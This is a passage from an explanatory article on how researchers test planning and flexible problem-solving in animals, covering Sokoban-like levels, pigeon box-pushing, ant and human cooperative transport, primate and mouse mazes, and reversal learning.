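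These results apply to the whole family of levels, which can be arbitrarily large, so a particular small level may still be trivial. The theory also does not predict which levels people will find hard. The standard test set for Sokoban programs has 90 levels with between 6 and 34 boxes, and the reported solutions take 97 to 674 pushes. People find the set only moderately difficult, because they break a level into smaller problems and recognise patterns from earlier ones, but no program solved all 90 levels until 2020. A researcher choosing levels for an animal would therefore need to check whether each one can be solved by a simple strategy the animal might use.

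### Three small levels

In these invented levels, P is the player, B the box, T the target and # an inner wall. Outer walls surround each room. Cell coordinates are (column, row), counted from the top left.

```
Level A      Level B      Level C
P . .        P . . .      P . . .
. B .        . B . .      . B . .
. . T        . # . .      # # . .
             . T . .      T . . .
```

In level A, the box starts at (2,2) and the target is at (3,3). The player can reach every side of the box, so there are four possible first pushes. Pushing the box left or up makes the level unsolvable, because the box gets stuck against a wall that the target isn't on. After a push right or down, one of the two available pushes moves the box onto the target and the other traps it in a corner. A subject that chooses among the available pushes at random therefore succeeds with probability 1/2 × 1/2, or one time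 in four.

This chance baseline depends on what the subject does at random. If it wanders one step at a time instead of choosing a push, its first push is safe three quarters of the time, because it starts in the corner nearest the two squares from which it can push the right way. The second push then succeeds half the time, so the overall success rate is 3/8. A researcher has to decide which kind of randomness better describes the animal.

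A subject can also solve level A every time by making whichever push brings the box nearest to the target. This greedy rule doesn't require looking beyond the next push, so an animal could get a perfect score on levels like this without planning.

Level B has an inner wall at (2,3), directly between the box and the target at (2,4). The player can push the box only left or right, and either push moves it further from the target. Pushing left traps the box against the left-hand wall, but the level is still solvable after a push to the right. The full solution is right, down, down, left.

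Random pushing rarely solves this puzzle. Let *p* be the chance of success after the correct first push, which takes the box to (3,2). Two of the four pushes from there are fatal. A third returns the box to its starting square, where the chance is *p*/2 because half of the first pushes are fatal. The fourth moves it down to (3,3). From there, one push moves it back up and the other moves it to the bottom row, where one push reaches the target and the other puts the box in a corner. The chance from (3,3) is therefore *p*/2 + 1/4. This gives *p* = (1/4)(*p*/2) + (1/4)(*p*/2 + 1/4), so *p* is 1/12. The chance from the start is half that, or 1 in 24.

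Level B is a much better test than level A, but one success is still weak evidence of planning. A subject following the greedy rule never starts if it refuses to push the box away from the target. But if it chooses the push that leaves the box the fewest squares from the target, and picks at random between equally good pushes, it solves level B one time in three. A subject that has only learned to keep boxes off the walls gets the first push right every time.

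Unlike Level B, Level C has a wrong push that looks better than the right one. The target moves to (1,4), and there is a second inner wall at (1,3). Pushing the box left now brings it closer to the target but traps it permanently above the new wall, so the greedy rule fails every time. The solution is to push the box right, down, down, left and left, which begins by moving it away from the target.

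| Level | Fewest pushes | Success with random pushes | Success with the greedy rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 in 4 | Always |
| B | 4 | 1 in 24 | 1 in 3 |
| C | 5 | 1 in 12 | Never |

(Level C is easier than B for a random pusher because the extra wall happens to rule out a late mistake.)

An animal that only tried to keep boxes off the walls would still make the correct first push in level C. A researcher could check for that habit by removing only the wall at (1,3), which makes left, down, down the shortest solution. A greedy subject would start by pushing left in both versions and get stuck in the original. A subject that avoids walls would start by pushing right in both, and would need at least five pushes in the new version instead of three. Only a subject whose first push depended on the wall at (1,3) would find the shortest solution to both. After many trials an animal could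 learn to use that wall as a cue, so the test should score only its first attempt at an unfamiliar layout.

### Pigeons that pushed a box under a banana

The best-known block-pushing experiment on animals is a version of Köhler's banana-and-box problem for pigeons. Pigeons don't normally push objects towards targets or climb on them to reach things, so researchers could control nearly everything the birds knew about either behaviour. In *'Insight' in the pigeon*, Epstein, Kirshnit and colleagues (1984) used 11 birds, a cardboard box 8 cm high and a small toy banana.

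In the full training, a bird learned to push the box towards a green spot that the researchers moved around the edge of the chamber. It received no food for pushing when the spot was absent. Separately, it learned to climb onto a fixed box and peck the banana hanging above. The researchers also left the bird alone with the banana out of reach until the bird stopped jumping and flying at it. For the test, they hung the banana 41 cm above the floor, put the box elsewhere and took away the spot. No bird had received food for pushing the box towards the banana.

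The first three pigeons tested behaved similarly. They stretched towards the banana and looked back and forth between it and the box. Then, rather suddenly, they began to push the box towards the banana, correcting its course as they went. They stopped when the box was underneath, climbed onto it and pecked the banana. People who watched the films often asked whether the pigeon had really done that.

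Other birds received only part of the training.

| What the birds had learned | Birds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full training | 4 | All solved it, three within two minutes and one after 24 minutes |
| Full training, except that they had not stopped jumping and flying at the banana | 1 | Solved it after about 7 minutes |
| Climbing and pecking, and pushing without a target | 2 | Pushed aimlessly; one solved it after more than 14 minutes |
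| Climbing and pecking, but not pushing | 2 | Never pushed the box |
| Pecking, but not climbing | 2 | Gave up within minutes, although the box was already under the banana |

(The bird that took 24 minutes had spent the first 20 under very bright filming lights. It solved the problem within four minutes after the researchers dimmed them.)

Each group was tiny, but the results were consistent with one another. The bird that pushed aimlessly for over 14 minutes before climbing in the right place shows how an animal can succeed by chance when it has plenty of time and the puzzle has no deadlocks.

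Epstein and colleagues explained the solution as a chain of learned behaviours. The birds had learned that reaching for a distant banana was useless, so they soon turned their attention to the box. They pushed it towards the banana because they had learned to associate both the banana and the green spot with food. Some birds that could push the box to the spot had not been trained to peck the banana, and they aimed the box at the banana only after that training. Once the box was under the banana, the scene matched the one in which the birds had learned to climb. Epstein (1987) added that when a recently successful behaviour stops working, animals tend to return to older behaviours that worked in similar conditions, which he called resurgence.

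If this account is right, changing what the birds learn should change the solution. *Pigeons, portals, and Pacman* (Rodrigues, Kirkman and colleagues, 2026) describes a replication by Luciano in which two pigeons learned to push the box away from the spot. In the final test, one pushed it away from the banana and the other didn't push it at all. That is what the account predicts, but Luciano's comparison birds didn't solve the problem either, which makes the evidence much weaker.

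Each part of the pigeons' solution came from their training, though the combination was new. An observer who saw only the test would probably credit them with insight. Köhler's chimpanzees are harder to interpret because nobody recorded what they had done with boxes before. The number of attempts before the reported one also matters. Another researcher cited a canary as having solved a similar problem with insight, but Epstein (1984), in *Pigeons, canaries and problem-solving*, pointed out that it had needed 25 rewarded trials before it moved its box smoothly.

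### Whether the pigeons knew what the box was for

A learned chain can explain the pigeons' behaviour, but the 1984 experiment did not rule out that they also understood why they needed the box. Cook and Fowler (2013) tried to separate the two explanations in *"Insight" in pigeons*.

Cook and Fowler first repeated the original test with two birds and found by accident that the details of training mattered. One bird spent its whole 20-minute test pushing the box around the arena, often close to the banana, without ever climbing on it. When they reread the 1984 paper, they realised they had skipped the step of teaching the bird to stop pushing when the target was absent. They had also given food the moment the box reached the target, so the bird may have learned to push until food appeared. They added periods without the target and a two-second delay before the food. Six sessions later the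 same bird solved the problem in 128 seconds, and every push brought the box closer to the banana. The other bird, which had the corrected training before its first test, took 166 seconds.

If the researchers had stopped after the first test, they would have recorded a failure for the species. But the later success is also weak evidence of understanding, because a fairly small change in when food arrived was enough to produce it.

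The main experiment used two blue boxes of the same size, one with a flat top and one with a funnel and blunt metal points sticking up, so that a pigeon could not comfortably stand on it. The birds learned to push both to a target equally well, and practised standing only on boxes of other colours. A pigeon that understood what the box was for should push the flat one under the banana and ignore the other, while one that was repeating learned behaviours should push both.

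The birds pushed both boxes. The bird from the first experiment had two tests of about ten minutes and solved neither. In the first, it moved the useless box 138 cm and the flat one 108 cm. A new bird reached the banana in all three of its two-box tests, after 214, 262 and 57 seconds. In its first test it mostly pushed the flat box, as a bird that understood the task would, but it pushed that box almost 6 metres, and only 53% of the movements brought the box closer to the banana. In its second test it moved the useless box further than the flat one. With only the flat box in the arena, the same bird needed 24 seconds, and 92% of the movements were in the right direction. It later learned within one session to push only the useless box for food, so it could tell the boxes apart.

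This is fairly strong evidence that these two birds did not work out from a box's shape whether they could stand on it, but weaker evidence about pigeons in general. Cook and Fowler accept that the birds might have chosen correctly if they had practised standing on the flat box itself, and note that pigeons are not good at handling objects. A third bird also failed with two boxes, but it was barely active and the researchers never tested it with one box.

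The single-box problem is closer to level A than to level C. The box started on open floor, and a bird could get it to the banana by pushing it closer each time, without ever having to push it away. The pigeons' success shows that they could combine two separately learned behaviours and aim a push at a new target.

Removing an obstacle requires even less control over where a block ends up, because the block only has to be out of the way. Behaviorist Book Club's *Removal of an obstacle* summarises a 1993 experiment by Nakajima and Sato in which pigeons first learned to push a small block for food. When the researchers later put the block in front of a key that the pigeons had to peck, the trained birds quickly slid it aside and pecked the key. Here too, someone who had not seen the earlier training could easily mistake the result for sudden insight.

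### Ants and people with the same load

Longhorn crazy ants, which are about 3 mm long, work in teams to carry home food that is too heavy for one ant. Ofer Feinerman's group at the Weizmann Institute of Science in Israel used this behavior to give ants and people the same puzzle (Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues, 2025, *Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans*).

The solvers had to move a T-shaped load through two narrow doorways. The solution takes an indirect series of turns, and the obvious move, pushing the long end of the T through the first door, is wrong. The researchers built the puzzle in several sizes with the same proportions, for single ants, groups of ants, single people and groups of people. For the ants, the load smelled of food and the nest lay beyond the second door. The people's load had wheels and handles with force sensors.

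Ants could communicate only through their pulls on the load, because pheromones are of little use in this puzzle. To match this, the researchers had some groups of people wear masks and glasses and forbade them to speak or gesture. Other groups could talk freely.

Group size had opposite effects in the two species. According to Giancotti, in *My Notes on: When Ants Are Smarter Than People*, very few single ants solved the puzzle. Groups of about seven eventually solved it roughly half the time, and groups of about 80 always did. People working alone solved it within about a dozen attempts about 60% of the time, but groups that could not talk did so only about 17% of the time. The largest human version had room for 26 people. People still did better than ants on average, though the best ant groups beat the worst human groups.

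Groups that could talk did about as well as people working alone, or slightly better. The Weizmann Institute of Science's *Collective problem solving ants vs. humans* reports that these groups did not match their best member. The researchers think the silent groups did badly because people went along with what they took to be the consensus, and so tried the most obvious moves first. This is the greedy rule again, and the puzzle is designed so that it works badly.

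The ants were just as greedy, but they did better in larger groups. In the researchers' model, an ant that has just taken hold of the load pulls towards the nest for about ten seconds, then pulls in whatever direction the load is already moving. With many ants, the load keeps going the same way for longer, and the researchers describe this persistence as a short-term memory that no single ant has. When the load hits a wall, it slides along the wall until it reaches an opening. Small groups change direction too easily and wander back into dead ends. The ants can always back the load out of a dead end, but in Sokoban, sliding things along walls would quickly produce a deadlock.

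Earlier work supports the idea that a group of ants can get round an obstacle its members know nothing about. *Emergent oscillations assist obstacle negotiation during ant cooperative transport* (2021) describes loads that swing from side to side in front of an obstacle until they clear it. The same two tendencies, pulling towards the nest and following the load, can produce this swinging without any ant sensing the obstacle. Fonio, Mersch and Feinerman (2025), in *Ants engaged in cooperative food transport show anticipatory and nest-oriented clearing*, found that some ants clear small debris from the path ahead of a moving load, which speeds up the delivery. These ants need no personal knowledge of the load, although their clearing looks planned from a distance.

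### Whether a colony belongs on the same scale as an individual

A researcher can give a colony and a person the same puzzle, count their attempts and plot both on the same graph. *The 2025 motile active matter roadmap* recommends scalable puzzles for this reason, and argues that they should be natural and pressing problems at every size. A neuron and a brain can't be compared this way because they never face the same problem.

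Putting ants and people on the same scale of ability is harder to justify. Dreyer and colleagues assume that the ants follow the same rules whatever the shape of the puzzle, while people can change tactics. A high score therefore supports different predictions about the two. Someone who solves the T puzzle by imagining the load's movements might well do the same with level C, but there is no reason to expect this of 80 ants whose success depends on the momentum of a shared load. To find out whether a colony has a broad ability, researchers would have to give it a battery of group tasks, and many standard tasks have no obvious group version.

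A fair comparison also requires matching physical effort. In another study of longhorn crazy ants, reported by Popular Science, researchers scaled the weight of the load to the number of ants so that larger groups would not succeed just by being stronger. Nearly every group size got through the easier mazes. Levels that every group can solve don't help compare them, just as level A doesn't help distinguish a planner from a greedy pigeon.

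### What a version for animals would need

A physical version would suit animals that already move objects, such as the elephant Kandula, who rolled a cube under hanging fruit. The boxes would have to be impossible to grip, so that the animals could only push them. Cook and Fowler noticed that their pigeons seemed to want to pull the box, and gave one bird a foam rim so that it could. This was sensible in their experiment, but being able to pull the boxes would remove the deadlocks from Sokoban.

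A computer program can enforce the rules of an on-screen puzzle and record every move. Rodrigues and colleagues showed that at least some pigeons can learn a game of this kind. Their birds moved a Pac-Man figure through a grid by pecking one of up to four dots around it. The pigeons first learned to steer the figure past barriers to a picture of a banana. Then, in separate sessions, they learned to reach a green spot through portals that carried the figure across the screen. The final test combined barriers, portals and the banana in five new layouts.

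Only three of the eight birds finished the training, which took them an average of 92 sessions. Monkeys might not be much quicker. *The prefrontal cortex* reports that rhesus monkeys needed more than three months of daily training to reach 90% success on a task that required planning three moves, and level C needs five pushes. Because most of the birds did not finish, the results describe the most persistent or trainable animals of the species.

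An animal cannot read the rules, so it would have to learn from experience that it can't pull a box back. If it failed level C without knowing this, the failure would not be evidence that it cannot plan. But while learning about stuck boxes, the animal would also learn rules of thumb, such as staying away from walls. Researchers could address this by including training levels in which pushing a box along a wall is correct. They could also use one-push levels to check that the animal knows the rules before testing it on longer ones. During the test, the program should not stop at the moment of deadlock, because the animal could learn from the sudden ending which push was wrong.

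Rodrigues and colleagues compared their birds with a computer program that moved the figure at random. In an early test with the banana one step away, the birds took an average of 2.4 unnecessary steps and the program about 15. This comparison was not demanding, since a bird that always headed for the banana would easily beat the program on an open grid. The new layouts were more revealing. In one of them, the route to the banana led first in the opposite direction, round a barrier and through a portal, and all three birds began by stepping towards the banana. They then corrected themselves and lost only a little time, whereas in Sokoban a wrong first push could have made the puzzle impossible to solve.

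A study of Sokoban in animals should therefore report the expected scores of both a random player and a greedy player, and should count only the first attempt at each new level. If an animal solved three different levels like C at the first try, that would rule out the greedy rule and make random pushing a poor explanation, since random pushing would succeed only about 1 time in 1,700. A greedy player who guessed between equally good pushes would still solve three levels like B 1 time in 27. Adding a mirror image of each level would show whether an animal simply prefers pushing to the right.

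## Mazes and games that call for planning

Mistakes are easier to undo in most mazes than in Sokoban, because a subject that enters a dead end can walk back out. Reaching the goal is therefore weak evidence of planning. Planning here means working out a suitable sequence of actions, or comparing several, before acting. An animal might plan its whole route, decide at each junction as it comes, or keep moving until it happens to arrive. Researchers can tell these methods apart only in a maze where they lead to different choices.

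### Getting through a maze without a plan

The simplest method is to follow one wall. In a maze without loops, a subject that always keeps its left side to the wall will reach the goal, because this route passes through every corridor. The method can fail in a maze with loops, where a subject that follows the outer wall will never reach a goal inside a free-standing group of walls. Wall-following is also slow, so researchers can often detect it by counting wrong turns.

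Following memorised turns is much faster than planning a route. An animal that always starts in the same place and finds food in the same place can learn to go left, right and right again without knowing the rest of the layout. Moving the start or the goal makes that sequence useless. Etienne, Guthrie and colleagues (2014), in *Easy Rider*, taught three rhesus monkeys to drive a wheelchair along a set route through a real maze, then ran tests to separate ways of remembering the route that successful runs alone could not distinguish. The monkeys relied at different times on the place where they got the reward, the direction they had taken to reach it, and a cue.

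An animal can also take whichever path points most nearly towards the goal. This is the greedy rule from Sokoban, and it fails when the correct route starts by leading away from the goal. The rule is often sensible in nature. According to *Innate heuristics and fast learning support escape route selection in mice*, mice running for shelter favour routes that are short and point towards it.

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* can find a short route through a maze without a nervous system. It first spreads through all the corridors. If there is food at two exits, it withdraws from the dead ends, and its tubes thicken on shorter routes and shrink on longer ones until a single thick tube connects the food, usually along the shortest route. The slime mould has in effect tried every corridor at once, which a mouse can't do. An animal's choice best shows planning when the animal makes it before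 going down either path.

### Steering a cursor through a maze

In an experiment published in 2003, four chimpanzees and three capuchins used a joystick to steer a cursor through 192 mazes on a screen. With few exceptions, they saw each maze only once. Each maze had one to five points where the animal had to choose between two paths. At just over half of these points, the layout was misleading, either because the correct path first led away from the goal or because the wrong path ended very close to it.

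| | Chimpanzees | Capuchins | Random choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes solved without error (range across animals) | 53–78% | 24–35% | 20% |
| Errors at misleading junctions | 13% | 54% | 50% |
| Errors at other junctions | 14% | 24% | 50% |

The capuchins were evidently drawn towards the goal, since they made more than twice as many errors at junctions where the layout was misleading. But they didn't always follow the greedy rule, or they would have been wrong at nearly all of those junctions. The chimpanzees did equally well at both kinds of junction. In most of their errors, they ran straight past a turning they should have taken, which looks more like a lapse of attention than a failure to see the route.

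A subject could solve a five-junction maze of this kind without planning five steps ahead, by looking down both paths at each junction and taking the one that didn't come to a dead end. The results are therefore good evidence that chimpanzees look ahead by one choice, but much weaker evidence that they plan further.

Practice might also explain the difference between the species. The chimpanzees had already solved many mazes of this type, while the capuchins had practised only on a simple H-shaped layout. The researchers had presented the mazes in order of difficulty, so the animals had more experience by the time they reached the hard ones. Fragaszy et al. (2009) therefore gave some animals the mazes in random order. The chimpanzees did equally well either way and still made fewer errors than the capuchins. The capuchins did better when the mazes became gradually harder.

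Pan et al. (2011) then had three capuchins practise the same 192 mazes repeatedly. Two of them eventually chose correctly as often as the chimpanzees had. Some of that improvement may have come from remembering particular mazes, but the result makes a fixed difference between the species less plausible.

Animals could reverse their mistakes in all of these mazes. In *Looking ahead?*, Beran, Parrish and colleagues made some mistakes permanent, as in Sokoban. Chimpanzees, rhesus macaques, capuchins and children aged 28 to 66 months tried 100 different mazes with one to three choices each. The university's summary, *Chimpanzees show ability to plan route in computer mazes* (2015), reports that the chimpanzees did better than both monkey species and that older children did better than younger ones. The monkeys struggled most when they had to change direction or move away from the goal.

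Because mistakes were permanent, the monkeys could not succeed by trial and error. The easiest mazes, where heading for the goal was enough, tested whether they could steer the cursor. But the hard mazes required self-restraint as well as foresight, since a monkey might see that the direct path was blocked and still be unable to stop itself from taking it. The same problem complicates the best-known planning test that apes can do by hand.

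### The paddle-box

For *A novel test of planning ability* (2013), Tecwyn, Thorpe and Chappell wanted a task that required neither tools nor a computer. They built an upright box with eight paddles on three levels and four possible exits at the bottom. Food rests on one paddle, and when the ape turns that paddle, the food rolls off to the left or right and drops to the level below. Only one exit is open, and the ape can't recover food that ends up at a blocked one.

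In the first experiment, the empty paddles were already sloping, so the food would slide all the way down as soon as it left its paddle. On the harder trials, the ape had to reset one or two empty paddles before touching the one with the food. Four bonobos and five orangutans took part. They succeeded in 7 of the 293 trials that required resetting one paddle and in none of the 209 that required resetting two. Three orangutans accounted for all seven successes. They may have been lucky, because orangutans turned irrelevant paddles about as often as relevant ones. The bonobos turned only the paddle with the food in 98% of their trials.

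In the second experiment, every paddle started flat. The food stopped at each level, and the ape could decide again. Three bonobos and seven orangutans took part, including three orangutans that had not taken part in the first experiment. Eight of the ten apes beat chance on all, or all but one, of the trial types the researchers could analyse. On the hardest type, which needed three correct turns, random turning would succeed one time in eight.

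Tecwyn and colleagues conclude that great apes can plan step by step but not in advance. They also discuss two other possible explanations for the apes' failure in the first experiment. The sight of food may have made it too hard to work on another paddle first, or the apes may not have understood how a sloping paddle would redirect the food. The easiest trials favour the second explanation. In those trials, an ape only had to turn the paddle holding the food in the right direction. There was no other paddle to adjust first, so the ape had no urge to resist, yet only one of the nine apes did better than chance.

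The greedy rule could also explain the successes in the second experiment, because the paddles were arranged so that an ape could solve every trial by turning the food towards the open exit at each level. Tecwyn noticed that orangutans sometimes turned the food away from the exit and still succeeded, which counts against the rule, but this was an informal observation. A habit of always turning the food in one direction is easier to rule out. The open exit normally stayed the same for a block of 12 trials, but when the researchers moved it between trials, two of the three orangutans they tested still succeeded.

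Researchers could separate planning from self-restraint by using tokens instead of food, or by making the ape wait briefly before it can reach the paddles. In several tests of self-restraint, children make fewer impulsive choices after a delay of only two seconds.

*Capuchin monkeys (Cebus [sapajus] apella) show planning in a manual maze task* (2018) describes a later study that gave the paddle-box to capuchins. The researchers began with the paths that were easiest to solve by chance and moved gradually to the hardest. Most of the monkeys solved every level, and as a group they also succeeded on new paths. Memorised sequences of turns can't explain that success, but it is weaker evidence against the greedy rule, because a monkey could also solve a new path by always turning the food towards the exit.

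### How many steps ahead

Voelter and Call (2014) used a stricter test of looking ahead, an upright maze with movable traps. Twelve great apes and 24 children moved a reward down through gaps on three levels. The researchers could move the traps to block different routes, so the best first move depended on obstacles further down. The younger apes and the five-year-olds planned up to two steps ahead, and older apes tended to do worse.

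Another method is to hide the later steps and see how far the animal gets. Chimpanzees and rhesus macaques had learned to select numerals or coloured squares on a screen in a fixed order. In some trials reported in *Sequential responding and planning in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and rhesus macaques* (2004), the researchers covered all the remaining items after the first selection, and the animals then beat chance for only one more. In other trials, the researchers swapped the positions of two items partway through. This caused more errors when the animal was about to select those two than when they came later in the sequence. Both results suggest that the animals had planned only their next selection.

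That limit may depend partly on the equipment, since these animals steered a cursor with a joystick, which is slow. In a similar task on a touch screen, chimpanzees seemed to look several steps ahead, perhaps because they could tap the items quickly before forgetting the items' positions. Memory is a plausible constraint, as *The prefrontal cortex* puts the visual working memory of chimpanzees at about two items, compared with about seven in human adults. Researchers who study monkeys' brains still use problems that take few steps. In *Cognitive control networks in human and macaque*, people and monkeys both solved a maze, but the monkeys' version had only two-step routes.

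Failing to prepare every step in advance doesn't by itself set apes apart from people. In *What Human Planning Can Tell Us About Animal Planning*, Martin-Ordas (2020) gave young adults and children aged four and five a problem that required two tools. The adults and many of the older children got the reward, but both age groups struggled to pick out the two correct tools before they started using one.

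*Vervet monkey (Chlorocebus pygerythrus) behavior in a multi-destination route* describes monkeys visiting feeding platforms arranged so that always going to the nearest one made the whole trip longer. Most of the monkeys did poorly, but one male often chose a first leg of 4 metres over one of 3.9 metres, which put him on the shortest overall route. He could have learned which first leg worked best over his 98 complete trials. Testing him on a new arrangement of platforms would show whether he had considered the whole route.

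### Mice in a branching labyrinth

Mice can learn a complicated route quickly. In *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration* (2021), Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues gave 20 mice, one at a time, free access to a dark labyrinth for seven hours. The path from the entrance split at a T-junction, and each arm split again, through six levels of branching to 64 dead ends. Ten of the mice were thirsty, and for them one dead end supplied water. Nobody trained or handled the mice during the experiment.

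All ten thirsty mice found the water within 34 minutes. Their rate of wrong turns on the way to it then fell by nearly two thirds for every ten or so drinks, and late in the night about three quarters of their trips from the entrance were perfect, with all six choices correct. An animal choosing randomly between left and right would make a perfect trip once in 64 attempts. This is a fairer baseline than the one in 729 expected from choosing randomly among left, right and back, because mice rarely turn back at a junction.

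The mice might have followed their own scent trail. To test this, the researchers waited until four mice knew the route, then rotated the maze by 180 degrees so that any trail led to the wrong dead end. Three of the mice went to the water before visiting that dead end, and the fourth made only one mistaken visit first. The mice did notice the change, and their visits to the wrong place nearly doubled, but they still went to the water five times as often. Because the rotation came after several hours, scent could still have helped them learn the route.

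Memorising six turns would be enough for a mouse to make a perfect trip from the entrance to the water, but not from elsewhere in the labyrinth. After about 35 minutes in the labyrinth, one mouse suddenly began making long, direct trips to the water from distant places five times as often as before. It had begun collecting water more often about 11 minutes earlier, so a general increase in thirst or effort doesn't explain the later change well. At least half of the thirsty mice showed sudden improvements. Rosenberg and colleagues describe these as moments of insight, although we can't tell from a sudden change what the mouse had worked out.

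The mice also found their way home surprisingly well. On their first deep trip into the labyrinth, most ran straight back to the entrance from a dead end, usually by a different route from the one they had taken in. They could have done this without a sophisticated sense of the layout, because of how the labyrinth was designed. A mouse leaving any dead end reaches each junction along the crossbar of the T, and the stem always leads out, so it can get home by turning into the stem every time.

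Simple rules can also produce efficient exploration. The researchers counted how many dead ends a mouse visited, including repeats, before it had seen 32 different ones, and divided 32 by that number to get an efficiency score. The mice averaged 0.39, compared with 0.23 for random wandering. Adding four turning habits, such as a tendency to alternate left and right, brought a simulated wanderer to about 87% of the mice's efficiency. A subject that always followed the left-hand wall would get a perfect score of 1, because it would visit every dead end once before repeating any. A high score is therefore not evidence of a mental map.

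In *Rapid spatial cognition in mice, with and without neocortex and hippocampus*, Zheng, Guimarães and colleagues (2026) studied mutant mice that lacked both of these brain structures, which are often credited with fast learning and memory. In a rearrangeable three-dimensional labyrinth, normal mice solved a complex route after a few rewards and generalised to similar problems. The mutants could do the same, but they took longer because they explored inefficiently. Good performance in a maze is therefore weak evidence of which parts of the brain an animal uses.

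### What individual moves reveal

An animal that knows a maze can have the same success rate as one that only heads for the goal. Suppose two mice each face 100 junctions. At 80 of them the correct path points towards the goal, and at the other 20 it points away. The first mouse always heads for the goal, so it is right 80 times. The second knows the layout but carelessly makes a mistake at one in five junctions of each kind, so it is also right 80 times. A researcher can tell them apart by looking at the 20 misleading junctions, where the first mouse gets none right and the second gets 16.

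Pereira, Godinho and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible route planning and rapid structure learning by mice in complex environments*, designed mazes for this comparison. Their apparatus was a grid of 36 small towers with removable walkways between them. A light showed the mouse which tower had water, and the goal changed after every trial, so the mouse could not rely on memorised turns. The researchers used a computer to generate about 170,000 layouts and chose two that often forced the mouse to move away from the goal.

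They then fitted a model to each choice the mice made. The model gives every available path a score:

score = *a* × (reduction in straight-line distance to the goal) + *b* × (reduction in distance along the walkways) + *c* × (1 if the mouse keeps going, 0 if it turns back)

The model predicts the chance of taking a path as *e* to the power of the path's score, divided by the sum of that quantity over all available paths. A mouse that only headed for the goal would have a large *a* and a *b* near zero, while one that knew the layout would have a large *b* and an *a* near zero. In the main experiment, with eight mice, both weights were positive, but *b* was considerably larger and grew as the mice gained experience of a maze. As a check on the model, simulated mice with the fitted weights improved at about the same rate as the real ones.

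The mice might instead have formed a separate habit for each goal. Learning 36 habits should take a long time, yet on both of the specially chosen layouts the mice beat chance at misleading junctions on the first day. Each session lasted about 45 minutes, however, so the mice had time to learn the layout by exploring it. The experiment is strong evidence that they used what they had learned flexibly. Pereira and colleagues say further work is needed to show how the mice did this, since a mouse could imagine possible routes one after another or simply have learned how far apart places are.

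Changes in performance over time can also help identify a strategy. *Mild movement sequence repetition in five primate species* compares the routes that vervets, Japanese macaques and three kinds of lemur took between several feeding sites. The monkeys' routes were nearly as short as possible from the start and did not improve, which suggests they followed a rule of thumb. The lemurs' routes got better with experience, as they would if the lemurs were learning from rewards.

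### Monkeys playing Pac-Man

In *Monkey plays Pac-Man with compositional strategies and hierarchical decision-making*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022) describe two macaques that learned to steer Pac-Man through a maze with a joystick. The monkeys earned juice by collecting pellets while two ghosts moved around the maze. If a ghost caught Pac-Man, the monkey had to wait before continuing. Eating a pellet called an energizer made the ghosts harmless and edible for 14 seconds.

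The researchers described the monkeys' play as a changing mixture of six simple strategies: collecting nearby pellets, heading for the richest part of the maze, going for an energizer, chasing a ghost, and avoiding each of the two ghosts. They estimated the weight of each strategy for each short stretch of play. The model predicted about 90% of the monkeys' moves. With the weights fixed for the whole game, it predicted 81% for one monkey and 83% for the other. Two models that chose each move directly from features of the game, without strategies, predicted 67% and 62%. One strategy usually dominated at any time, which suggests that the monkeys simplified the game by attending to one part of it.

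A model whose weights can keep changing has more freedom to fit the data, so higher accuracy alone doesn't prove that the monkeys switched strategies. When Yang and colleagues tested the method on simulated play, it recovered the weights they had used to generate that play. They also compared its results with eye measurements they hadn't used to fit the model. The monkeys looked at ghosts most when, according to the model, they were chasing them, and their pupils widened briefly around the inferred switches.

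Predicting the monkeys' moves from simple strategies doesn't show that they plan, and most of the six strategies are close to the greedy rule. Better evidence comes from how the monkeys used energizers. In 956 cases, they hunted the ghosts straight after eating an energizer. In 3,265 others, they went on collecting pellets and caught a ghost apparently by accident. Before the hunts, the monkeys were already moving towards the ghosts and looking at them more often, as they would if they had planned the attack. But the ghosts were also closer then, which could explain part of the difference.

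The monkeys sometimes steered Pac-Man into a ghost when the remaining pellets were far away. Being caught returned Pac-Man to its starting position, which was often nearer to the food, and the monkey had only a short wait. These deaths were probably not failed escapes, because after a failed escape Pac-Man did not end up closer to the pellets, and the monkeys' pupils were larger, which suggests that they had not expected to be caught. However, after many games a monkey could have learned that this move works and made it without imagining the result each time.

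### Predicting where a ball will fall

One way to plan is mental simulation, in which an animal imagines what would happen before it acts. The Carney Institute for Brain Science's *Monkeys have a mind's eye, too* describes a test of this with a game called Planko. Two macaques looked at a board full of obstacles and predicted whether a falling ball would land on the left or the right, earning juice for correct answers. Their choices and eye movements suggested that they were imagining the ball's path.

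A monkey could also have learned which patterns of obstacles usually send the ball left, without imagining any movement. To compare these explanations, the researchers trained two artificial neural networks on the task. A recurrent network, which processes an image in repeated steps, matched the monkeys' behaviour best, and its behaviour was more consistent with simulation. The researchers also scanned one monkey's brain while it looked at still boards. Areas that respond to motion became active, much as they did when the ball fell. Together these findings make simulation the better explanation, though the brain data come from a single animal. Planko also requires only a prediction, whereas planning requires imagining the results of several possible actions and choosing between them.

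Another test of prediction checked for memorisation more directly. Two monkeys used a joystick to move a paddle and intercept a ball that passed out of sight. According to *Recurrent neural networks with explicit representation of dynamic latent variables*, the researchers trained the monkeys on 50 combinations of the ball's starting position and speed and kept another 150 for later. *Dynamic tracking of objects in the macaque dorsomedial frontal cortex* reports that the monkeys coped with new combinations on the first trial and that their errors followed a pattern similar to people's.

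## Puzzle boxes and flexible problem-solving

A puzzle box is a container that an animal has to open, usually to get food. Each of Thorndike's boxes opened the same way every time, so the cats' escape times showed only how well they had learned one solution. To find out whether an animal is flexible, researchers have to change the problem after the animal has solved it.

Researchers test flexibility in three main ways. They can block the solution an animal has been using, as in a multi-access box, and see whether it finds another. In reversal learning, they stop rewarding a previously rewarded choice and count the mistakes the animal makes before it switches. They can also give it a transfer test, where the familiar cues no longer help. The results can differ between tests because an animal that quickly gives up an old habit may still be slow to find a new method.

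### Dropping a rule that no longer pays

In a simple reversal task, the food is under the red cup on every trial until the animal reliably chooses red. The researcher then moves the food to the blue cup without warning. An animal that has learned the first rule perfectly will choose red on the next trial, so the best it can do is make one error.

An animal that makes few errors may just be a fast learner. Suppose an animal's expectation of finding food is 1 for the red cup and 0.2 for the blue one, which it has rarely tried. It always picks the cup with the higher expectation, and each time it finds the red cup empty, its expectation for red falls by a fixed fraction. If that fraction is a fifth, the expectation after *n* errors is 0.8 to the power *n*, and the animal switches to blue after eight errors. If the fraction is a half, it switches after three. An animal that switches after three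 errors looks more flexible than one that switches after eight, but it follows the same procedure and only learns faster.

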